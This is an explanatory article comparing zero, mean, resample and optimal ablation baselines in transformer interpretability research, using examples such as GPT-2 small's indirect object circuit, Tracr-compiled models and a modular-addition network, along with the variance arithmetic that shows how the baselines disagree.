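# Zero, mean and resample ablation: choosing a baseline for algorithmic models and for language models

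## What an ablation baseline is, and the two kinds of model compared

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a neural network does. They replace the part's output with something else, run the network again and measure how its behaviour changes. The replacement value is called the ablation baseline. Three baselines are common: a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the part's average output over a set of inputs (mean ablation), and the part's output on a different input (resample ablation). Ablation is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, a field that uses a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithm the network runs. Researchers in this field use ablation both to find the parts behind a behaviour and to test proposed explanations of it.

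### Why removing a part means putting something in its place

The networks compared here are transformers, the design used in today's language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer normally has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs are the model's components.

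Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give the usual picture of how components interact. A shared channel, the residual stream, runs through the whole model. The token vectors go in first. After that every head and every MLP reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, put this in symbols. The stream starts as $x_0$, an array with one row of width $d$ for each token. If attention layer $i$ has heads $h_{i,1}, h_{i,2}, \dots$, then the layer changes the stream from $x_i$ to

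$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i),$$

and the MLP adds a term of its own in the same way. At the end a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and from the logits come the model's probabilities.

So a late component receives the sum of what all the earlier ones wrote. Dropping one head's term from that sum is the same as setting its output to zero, so removing a head still means choosing a value for its output. Training fitted the later components to a stream that always contained this head's contribution. Suppose the head writes 5.0 along some direction on every prompt, give or take 0.2 depending on which names the prompt contains. Setting its output to zero shifts the stream by about 5.0, although only the 0.2 depended on the names. Wang and colleagues warn that later components may rely on the average value as a built-in offset, and they found zero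 ablation noisy in practice. Replacing the output with its average avoids that shift but requires choosing which inputs to average over.

### The three baselines on one prompt

Component $c$ produces the output $a_c(x)$ on input $x$. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) borrows notation from causal inference, writing $M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_c = \tilde{a}))$ for the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter overwrites $a_c$ with $\tilde{a}$ during the run. The baselines differ only in $\tilde{a}$.

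- Zero ablation: $\tilde{a} = 0$.
- Mean ablation: $\tilde{a} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} a_c(x')$. The set $D$ is the reference distribution.
- Resample ablation: $\tilde{a} = a_c(x')$ for one other input $x'$, which the experimenter either draws at random from $D$ or pairs with $x$ on purpose.

(There are others. Li and Subramani also mention Gaussian noise on the token vectors, and a constant that researchers tune so that ablation does the least possible damage.)

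*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the example prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues named this task indirect object identification and worked out in detail how GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, performs it. The components they found include three Name Mover Heads. At the last position of the prompt, these heads attend to the earlier names and copy the one they attend to into the output. One of them, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), adds roughly this information to the residual stream here: a name comes next, and the name is Mary.

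Zero ablation removes both halves of that message, along with anything else the head adds on every prompt. For mean ablation, the reference distribution could be prompts of the same shape with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Averaging over many such prompts cancels out the particular names but keeps "a name comes next". Resample ablation from the Gary and Nora prompt alone also keeps "a name comes next", but it adds a trace of whichever name the head copied in that prompt. Mean and resample ablation therefore keep what is constant across the reference distribution and remove what varies, so the choice of distribution determines what they remove.

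Most experimenters pair their prompts by hand. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a similar one with a change that alters the behaviour. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" is one corruption of the example, and it flips the answer to "John". The Gary and Nora prompt is another, and it has no right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, go through half a dozen corruptions of a nearly identical sentence and warn that each one picks out only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts.

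Activation patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: one on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one in which a chosen activation is copied across while the rest of the model runs as normal. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run is resample ablation, or "noising". Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is "denoising", and it shows which parts can restore the behaviour. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Miller and colleagues treat "activation patching" and "resample ablation" as synonyms, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses "interchange ablation" for the same operation.

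### Circuits, and two different questions to ask of them

Every component's output stays in the stream, where any later component can read it, so the model is a graph with components as nodes and an edge from each component to each later one. Node ablation replaces a component's output for everything downstream, while edge ablation replaces it along a single connection. In GPT-2 small, head 8.6 influences where head 9.9 attends. Ablating node 8.6 changes the input of every later layer, while ablating the edge from 8.6 to 9.9 replaces 8.6's output only in the input to 9.9.

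A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim is responsible for a task. Wang and colleagues propose a circuit for identifying indirect objects that has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

Ablation can answer two questions about such a claim, and they're easy to confuse. Ablating one component in an otherwise intact model tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is enough. In the notation above, with $C$ for the circuit, the second experiment computes

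$$F(x) = M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = \tilde{a}) \text{ for all } a \notin C).$$

Ablating a component on its own can cause no visible damage even when the component matters. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, but the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally contribute little to this behaviour, had compensated. This effect is called self-repair.

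A test that ablates everything outside the circuit depends far more on the baseline, because so much of the model runs on replacement values. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia-1.4b, a larger language model, with an algorithm called ACDC, which drops an edge whenever ablating it changes the output by less than a set threshold. The model's graph has 80,581 edges, and the circuits kept 2.8% of them on average. Testing such a circuit by itself means filling about 78,000 edges with values from the baseline. Results in *Circuit Condensation* fit this reasoning, since sensitivity to the baseline seems to grow with the share of edges ablated.

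Both kinds of experiment need a score. The most common one for indirect objects is the logit difference, here $\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$. It averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 examples. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with the rest ablated, reproduces the full model. Miller and colleagues score it by how much of the full model's logit difference the circuit recovers, in per cent. With $\Delta_M(x)$ for the full model's logit difference on prompt $x$ and $\Delta_F(x)$ for the circuit's, the score is

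$$100 \cdot \frac{\Delta_F(x)}{\Delta_M(x)}.$$

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87% with mean ablation. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, which does not make it a better circuit. A negative score means that the circuit favours "John".

The other common score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities over all possible next tokens:

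$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

with $p$ from the full model and $q$ from the ablated one. It is zero when the two agree exactly, so on this measure a lower number means a more faithful circuit. The choice of score interacts with the choice of baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference is blind to components that raise "Mary" and "John" alike. If zero ablation destroys the information that a name comes next, both logits may fall together. The logit difference would then hardly move, while the KL divergence would rise as probability shifts to words that aren't names.

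Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation experiment, including the baseline, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same choice on all six.

### Algorithmic models and language models

An algorithmic model is a small network built for one formally defined task. The best-known trained example is a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Its input is always of the form "$a$ $b$ =", and its output should be the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by 113. It has one layer, with 4 attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered it completely and found that it represents each number as a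 set of rotations around a circle, at five "key frequencies", and adds numbers by composing the rotations. Ablating the key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance.

The model has only $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs, so an experimenter can run it on all of them and compute an exact average without having to decide what a typical input looks like.

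Other algorithmic models are not trained. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, is a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The program is known in advance, so researchers can check an ablation result against it. Miller and colleagues work with two Tracr models. One, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". It has two layers with one attention head each, and the program does not use the first head.

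Language models, by contrast, learn to predict the next token of general text, and their ability to do any one task is a by-product of that training. GPT-2 small, from 2019, is the standard test case, mostly because its indirect object circuit has been studied more than any other. The Pythia models come in different sizes and are all trained on The Pile, a public collection of text. Bayat Makou and colleagues use five of them, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with residual streams 512 to 2,048 numbers wide.

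| Model | How researchers made it | Layers | Attention heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | trained on one task | 1 | 4 |
| X-Proportion | compiled with Tracr | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-2 small | trained on general text | 12 | 12 |
| Pythia-70m | trained on general text | 6 | 8 |
| Pythia-160m | trained on general text | 12 | 12 |
| Pythia-410m | trained on general text | 24 | 16 |
| Pythia-1b | trained on general text | 16 | 8 |
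| Pythia-1.4b | trained on general text | 24 | 16 |

The claim is that the choice of baseline matters little for algorithmic models and a great deal for language models. This is plausible because in a network that only adds two numbers, a component has little to carry besides the sum, so the three baselines should remove much the same thing. In a language model, a single head may carry the name, the fact that a name comes next and bits of grammar, and the baselines differ in which of these they delete. The results for GPT-2 small fit this explanation. When Miller and colleagues re-tested the indirect object circuit, resample ablation gave systematically lower faithfulness than mean ablation. When they also varied other details of the method, some scores rose above 100% and others fell below zero.

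Both halves of the claim have exceptions, though. X-Proportion is about as algorithmic as a model can be, but Miller and colleagues show that zero ablation and resample ablation give different circuits for it. One of its edges carries information about token positions, which is the same on every input. Resampling therefore preserves this information, but zero ablation removes it, so the edge is in the circuit only under zero ablation.

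Li and Subramani ablated task circuits in five language models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, first with zeros and then with means, and the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.97. In *Circuit Condensation*, by contrast, circuits in two models of similar or smaller size score 0.00 when mean ablation replaces resample ablation. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Li and Subramani removed the circuit and left the rest of the model running, whereas *Circuit Condensation* kept the circuit and ablated the rest. Li and Subramani also didn't try resample ablation, so their correlation covers only two of the three baselines.

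## What each baseline removes, and when the three agree

Zero ablation and mean ablation differ in exactly one thing, the component's average output. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in language models trained for mathematical reasoning, make this explicit by splitting a head's output in two. Without the subscript for the component, the split is

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

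The constant $\mu$ is the average output over the reference distribution. The varying part $\delta(x)$ is the output on input $x$ minus that average, so it averages to zero over the distribution. The head from the earlier example has $\mu = 5.0$ and a $\delta(x)$ between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation removes $\delta(x)$ and keeps $\mu$. Resample ablation also keeps $\mu$, provided $x'$ comes from the same reference distribution, but it replaces $\delta(x)$ with $\delta(x')$, so later layers still receive a varying part, but from the wrong prompt. The reference distribution determines what counts as constant, so "a name comes next" belongs to $\mu$ only if a name should come next in every reference prompt.

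### The expected change in a linear model

To see how far the baselines can disagree, suppose a component outputs a single number $\delta$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The model's output $y$ is $\delta$ plus terms from other components, which the ablation leaves unchanged. The experimenter ablates the component on many prompts and averages the squared change in $y$.

Zero ablation changes $y$ by $-(\mu + \delta(x))$, mean ablation by $-\delta(x)$, and resample ablation by $\delta(x') - \delta(x)$. The averages are

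$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[(\mu+\delta(x))^2] = \mu^2 + 2\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\delta(x)^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2,\\
\text{mean:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[\delta(x)^2] = \sigma^2,\\
\text{resample:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[(\delta(x')-\delta(x))^2] = \sigma^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(x')\,\delta(x)] + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle term for zero ablation vanishes because $\delta$ averages to zero. The middle term for resampling vanishes for the same reason, given that the experimenter draws $x'$ independently of $x$. If $y$ depends on the component through a weight $w$, this multiplies all three results by $w^2$.

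In statistics, the factor of two appears in permutation importance, which measures how much a predictive model relies on an input variable. The method shuffles that variable's values across the data and records how much the error grows, which amounts to resample ablation of an input. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that in an additive model this increase is twice the variance of the variable's own term.

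The factor shrinks when the replacement resembles the original. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) shows this in a linear model where an input with variance 1 and coefficient $\beta$ has permutation importance $2\beta^2$. If the replacement must be consistent with a second input that has correlation $\rho$ with the first, the importance falls to $2\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$. The same happens with hand-paired prompts, which share most of their words. If $\delta(x)$ and $\delta(x')$ have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, the expected squared change is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. When $r$ is above 0.5, resampling changes the output less than mean ablation does.

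### Two components that swap places

Component A writes a large constant and varies little. Component B has a mean of zero and varies more.

| Component | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Zero ablation makes A look six and a half times as important as B, while mean and resample ablation make B look four times as important as A. Both results are correct, because deleting A shifts the output by about 5, and B contributes more of the difference between prompts. The two rankings disagree once A's mean exceeds $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7.

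If $\mu = 0$ for every component, the three columns become $\sigma^2$, $\sigma^2$ and $2\sigma^2$, and all three baselines rank the components the same way. Mean and independent resample ablation give the same ranking whatever the means are. These two can still produce different circuits, because search algorithms such as ACDC compare each change with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 on the squared change, a search would keep A under resample ablation and drop it under mean ablation.

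A real component writes a vector, and later layers read it along particular directions. The formulas still hold for any one direction, with $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ as the mean and variance of the output along it. So in the linear case, a large mean has no effect if it lies in directions that no later layer reads.

Small means can matter a good deal when an experimenter ablates many components at once, as in testing a circuit by itself. Take 100 components, each with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, whose varying parts are independent. For a single component, zero ablation gives 1.25 and mean ablation gives 1, so the choice hardly matters. For all 100 together the constants add up to 50. Zero ablation then gives $50^2 + 100 = 2{,}600$, and mean ablation gives 100. (Constants with opposite signs would partly cancel, and the gap would be smaller.)

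Results from language models are roughly in line with this. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher in most of the models it tested, where mean activations were close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where mean activations were often further from zero. This is weaker support than it looks because the replacement value was a single average over all units and layers, so the two ablations were nearly the same wherever that average was near zero.

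*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another case of agreement, in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. The standard deviations were 6 to 7 points, so the two results are hard to tell apart. The varying part of these heads' output evidently matters a lot. But a comparison on one group of five heads can't show whether the two baselines would rank heads in the same order.

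### What the linear account leaves out

**Later layers are not linear.** Suppose a component outputs $+1$ on half the prompts and $-1$ on the other half, and the next layer squares this output, which discards the sign. The linear formulas predict a squared change of 1 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampling. Zero and mean ablation both replace the output with 0, so the square falls from 1 to 0 and the squared change is 1, as predicted. Resampling replaces the output with $+1$ or $-1$, so the square stays at 1 and the squared change is 0 rather than 2.

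The mean is a problem in this example because the component never outputs 0. Name Mover Heads may have a similar problem, since their output averaged over many prompts is a blend of many names, which no single prompt produces. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) points out that the mean is the best constant replacement for a component's output if the loss is squared error and the rest of the model is linear in that output, but that it can be arbitrarily poor without linearity.

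**Normalisation makes components interact.** Before each attention layer and each MLP, a transformer rescales every token's vector to a standard length, roughly by dividing the vector by its own length. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and one component always writes 4 in the first while the rest of the model writes 3 in the second. The vector $(4, 3)$ has length 5, so the next layer receives $3/5 = 0.6$ in the second coordinate. Zero-ablating the component leaves $(0, 3)$, which has length 3, so the next layer now receives $3/3 = 1.0$ there. The rest of the model's signal has grown by two thirds, although the ablated component never wrote in that coordinate.

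Mean ablation would have changed nothing here, because the component's output is constant. But if the component wrote $+4$ on half the prompts and $-4$ on the others, its mean would be 0, and mean ablation would inflate the other coordinate as much as zero ablation does. Resampling would keep the length at 5.

**A resampled value can carry a definite wrong answer.** Li and Janson distinguish damage by deletion, which removes information about $x$, from damage by spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the model treat $x$ as some other input, or can contradict the rest of the stream so badly that later activations resemble nothing from training.

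Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. The full model is certain of the right label. If ablation only deleted the information, a sensible output would be 50/50, and the KL divergence from the full model would be $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

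The infinite divergence comes from assuming perfect certainty, but resampling still scores worse without that assumption. If the full model gives the right label 99% probability, a replacement that leaves the model undecided produces a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, while the other input's value produces 4.50. An independent draw picks the other input half the time, so resampling averages 2.25 nats, about three and a half times the divergence of the undecided model.

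Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, found a case of this kind in GPT-2 small. They gave it factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and intervened at the last token. For each prompt, they either zeroed a layer's output or replaced it with the layer's output on another prompt, chosen from the ten most similar in difficulty and in how much each layer contributed to the answer. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions. Over 500 prompt pairs, this MLP ranked first of the model's 24 attention and MLP layers under replacement, but ninth under zero ablation.

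Resampling this MLP's output caused an expected squared change 2.31 times as large as zeroing it did. If the later layers were linear, this ratio would be $2\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ for independent draws, which can't exceed 2, and replacements that resemble the original should lower it further. The excess is most likely due to nonlinearity in the later layers, although it is small enough that sampling error may explain part of it.

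Guo and colleagues use the difference between the two results, swap minus zero, to sort components. A positive difference marks a component that mainly carries content specific to the prompt. A negative one marks what they call a substrate, a component whose absence does more harm than content from another prompt. (They divide both results by twice the variance of the model's output, which doesn't affect the sign.) In the linear account the difference is

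$$2\sigma^2 - (\mu^2 + \sigma^2) = \sigma^2 - \mu^2,$$

which is $-24$ for component A and $+4$ for component B. So their two categories correspond closely to a large $\mu$ and a large $\delta$. They tie the label to the task, the prompts and the score, which means that a component can be a substrate for one task and carry content for another.

Resampling uses a value that the network really produced, but it can still create a combination of activations that never occurs, because the network produced that value alongside different activations. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes the corresponding complaint about shuffled input variables. If height is shuffled independently of age, some rows of the data describe two-year-olds who are six feet tall. Li and Janson argue that practically every intervention inside a network has this fault, since the other neurons in a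 layer almost determine the value of any one of them. Being off-distribution therefore doesn't count against one baseline more than another. The choice should depend on whether the replacement changes what later layers compute, beyond the loss of information about $x$.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a baseline that keeps spoofing as low as a constant can. They ask how well the model could still do on a task without the component, and they measure the damage by the ablation loss gap. This is the ablated model's average loss, scored against the full model's own predictions, minus the full model's loss on the same score. For KL divergence and squared error the full model's loss is zero, so the gap for a constant replacement $c$ is

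$$g(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = c)),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that makes the gap smallest:

$$a^* = \arg\min_c\, g(c).$$

Replacing a component's value with zero, the mean or an independently resampled value gives an expected gap at least as large as replacing it with $a^*$, for the same component, loss and set of prompts. For zero and mean ablation, this follows from the definition of $a^*$ as the constant that minimizes $g$, because 0 and $\mu$ are also constants, with gaps $g(0)$ and $g(\mu)$.

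Resampling uses a different replacement on each run, so the argument needs one more step. Fix the donor prompt $x'$ for a moment. The replacement $a(x')$ is then a constant too, and its average gap over all prompts $x$ is $g(a(x'))$, which is at least $g(a^*)$. This holds for every donor, so it also holds for the average over donors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[g(a(x'))\big] \ge g(a^*).$$

Fixing $x'$ while averaging over all $x$ is valid only if the two are independent. Hand-paired prompts don't meet this condition, because the donor depends on $x$. A corrupted prompt with the same sentence structure as the clean one can carry useful information about it, so it could in principle give a smaller gap than any constant.

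In the linear case with squared error, $g(c) = (\mu - c)^2 + \sigma^2$. The minimum is at $c = \mu$, so optimal ablation and mean ablation are the same, and setting $c = 0$ gives the formula for zero ablation. In the squaring example, the optimal constant is $+1$ or $-1$ and the gap is zero, which is correct because the model does not use the component's sign.

No formula gives $a^*$ in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with KL divergence as the loss. They do this on the indirect object task for each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, one at a time.

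| Baseline | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this baseline's, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

Resampling did about 1.4 times as much damage as mean ablation on average, while the linear account predicts a factor of 2. For the median component, the optimal constant did far less damage than mean or zero ablation. It carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do, so Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage they cause to spoofing. If they are right, two thirds of the median component's damage from mean ablation, and almost nine tenths of its damage from zero ablation, would be unrelated to the information the component carried.

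There are reasons for caution about that reading. Li and Janson concede that a tuned constant may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, in which case the gap understates what the component does in the intact model. They also say that some spoofing can remain, because a component that always conveys something definite may have no neutral value. The inequality concerns only the size of the gap, so it doesn't guarantee that optimal ablation ranks components correctly or that a constant tuned for KL divergence would do well on the logit difference.

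As a rough check on the ranking, Li and Janson compared each baseline with resampling from paired prompts that differ only in the names. They regard this as the best of the earlier methods. Optimal ablation had the highest rank correlation with it, at 0.907. Resample and mean ablation had nearly equal correlations of 0.828 and 0.825, as the linear account would suggest for two baselines that both keep $\mu$. The correlation for zero ablation was much lower, at 0.590.

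### The case for zero ablation

On this evidence, zero ablation looks like the worst of the common choices. Li and Subramani used it for their main experiments, but they note that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

A network trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, can learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson consider using dropout for this purpose but reject it for interpretability. Retraining changes the model under study, and dropout encourages a network to spread each task over many components, which makes any single component harder to interpret.

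Li and Janson leave the first position out of their zero ablation because zeroing it would erase output that mean and resample ablation preserve. Every prompt begins with the same padding token, so a component's output at that position always equals $\mu$, and $\delta$ is zero. Attention heads may read from this position when nothing else in the prompt is relevant to them.

Still, some researchers want to remove $\mu$ along with $\delta$. Deleting a head to make a model smaller removes both, so someone who plans to do this needs to know how the model behaves without either. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour may also want to remove both. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) trained a search to find edges in GPT-2 small whose ablation makes the model less likely to produce toxic text. The search selected 12 of 11,611 edges with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation,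 for a similar effect. We would expect this difference if zeroing an edge removes more than averaging it does. However, the two searches also weighted toxicity slightly differently, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

Park and colleagues make the most explicit argument for zero ablation. They compared language models before and after training for mathematical reasoning and identified attention heads that appear in a model's circuits only after that training. They wanted to know how the model's test scores change when a group of these heads is "completely turned off". They accept that mean ablation is often preferable for a task like indirect object identification, where a well-matched reference distribution exists. But prompts in open-ended mathematics differ in length, content and how far the reasoning has progressed, so they found it hard to decide what to average over.

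They tried mean ablation in a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They replaced the output of five of the new reasoning heads, and separately of five heads from the original model's circuits, with each head's average for the token position. Ablating either group lowered the score on AMC, a set of competition problems, from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups. In the main experiments, which zeroed groups of 5 to 10 heads, the AMC score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. Zeroing a third group, taken from a circuit for answering trivia questions, lowered it to 0.

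Park and colleagues blame the weak separation on the reference distribution, but it could also be a correct result. The varying parts of the two groups may matter about equally, and zero ablation may be separating the groups by their constants, as it does with components A and B. Sharper separation does not by itself make a baseline more accurate. The collapse to 0 also occurred on the three other benchmarks, all of them mathematics or science, and losing a constant that the whole model depends on would explain that more easily than losing trivia. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, zeroing the trivia heads lowered the AMC score by only 2.4 points.

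The pilot covers one model, one benchmark and one pair of head groups, which is too little to decide between these explanations. Park and colleagues treat a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely, and they leave resample and optimal ablation to future work.

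## Choosing the reference distribution

For the network that adds modulo 113, the reference distribution can be all 12,769 inputs. The two numbers and the equals sign are always in the same positions. Any other input is a reasonable donor for resample ablation, since every input is a valid problem with one right answer.

The exact mean over these inputs cancels individual numbers completely. The rotations that represent a number $a$ have the coordinates $\cos(2\pi ka/113)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/113)$ for each key frequency $k$. As $a$ runs from 0 to 112, these values give 113 evenly spaced points on a circle, and such points average to the circle's centre:

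$$\frac{1}{113}\sum_{a=0}^{112}\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{113} = \frac{1}{113}\sum_{a=0}^{112}\sin\frac{2\pi ka}{113} = 0.$$

An average over seven sums picked at random would still lean towards the numbers in those seven.

Some algorithmic tasks require a choice of reference distribution even though every input can be listed. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for testing explanations of networks, includes a test case in which a small model decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences of 20 parentheses, only $\frac{1}{11}\binom{20}{10} = 16{,}796$, or 1.6%, are balanced, so the mean over all sequences is very close to the mean over unbalanced ones. Someone who wants a midpoint between the two answers has to weight the balanced sequences more heavily.

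There is no usable list of possible inputs for ordinary text. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{66}$ sequences of that length, nearly all of them gibberish. Real text also varies in length, and there is no agreed alternative to a sentence about John and Mary.

### What each choice removes from the John-and-Mary prompt

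Narrowing the reference distribution moves information out of the varying part of a component's output, $\delta(x)$, and into the constant part, $\mu$. The law of total variance shows how much. Let $a$ be the output along one direction, and let $h$ be some property of the prompt, such as its sentence template. Then

$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid h]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid h)\big],$$

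which is the variance between templates plus the average variance within a template. A single mean over all prompts removes both kinds of variation. If the experimenter takes a separate mean for each template and uses the one that matches the prompt, only the variation within templates goes.

| Where the replacement comes from | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompts for the same task, same template | which names occur, the place, the object | grammar, "a name comes next", "one name is repeated" |
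| Mean over prompts with three unrelated names, same template | all of the above, and the repetition | grammar, "a name comes next" |
| One matched prompt, with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave" | which name is repeated, and so which name is the answer | both names and their order, the place, the object, "one name is repeated", grammar, "a name comes next" |
| Mean over general text | nearly everything specific to this prompt, including its grammar and "a name comes next" | whatever the component outputs on average across all text |

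Wang and colleagues average over prompts with three unrelated names, which they call the ABC distribution. They decided against averaging over the task's own prompts because that would leave too much useful information in place. Solving the task means discarding the repeated name and outputting the other one, so the fact that a name is repeated is part of the solution, and the average would preserve it. If every prompt in the average repeated its first name, as the John-and-Mary prompt does, the average would also preserve the repeated name's position. The heads that steer attention away from that name could then keep working while "ablated", and an experimenter would conclude that they don't matter.

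They also take a separate mean for each of their 15 sentence templates, because the token at a given position may be the subject in one template and a verb in another, and they wanted to preserve grammatical information unrelated to the task. The places and objects in the prompts are random, so the mean averages over words like "store" and "drink" as well as the names.

The ABC prompts are a sensible choice, but they aren't neutral. None of them repeats a name, so a head that detects repetition will signal "no repetition" on every one. Substituting its average output on these prompts into the John-and-Mary prompt may then falsely signal that no name is repeated there, which is the kind of damage Li and Janson call spoofing.

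ABC means already carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to select which name. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that predicts a name. A mean over general text should also work. Most words in ordinary text don't precede a name, so this mean would carry little information that a name comes next, but it would keep the component's constant offset. The resulting circuit is larger because it must also include the mechanism that predicts a name.

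### Matched prompts and the information they share

A matched prompt gives much finer control. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Substituting activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model stores the language of the prompt, and substituting those from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts handle the landmark. They compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find what determines which fact the model retrieves.

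They list similar variations for the indirect object task. The table shows the three names in the order they occur, so the clean prompt is listed as John, Mary, John.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Alice | which names occur, with the structure unchanged |
| John, Mary, Mary | the answer and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | the answer but not its position, since it is the second name both times |
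| John, Mary, Alice | whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | all of these |

(How narrow a variation to use depends on whether the experiment is meant to find components or to confirm a circuit.)

The experiment can't detect the effect of anything the two prompts share. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts with the names John, Mary, John and John, Mary, Mary are identical through the comma, so every component has the same outputs in both runs at the first nine tokens, and patching there changes nothing. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes Previous Token Heads, which copy the first "John" onto the token after it. This pair of prompts can't detect them at that position, however important they are, but replacing the second prompt with one that uses the names Alice, Bob,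 Charlie can.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has few connections and circuits are easier to read. They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. One task is to predict whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable's name, which depends on whether the program created the variable as a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the line that creates the variable.

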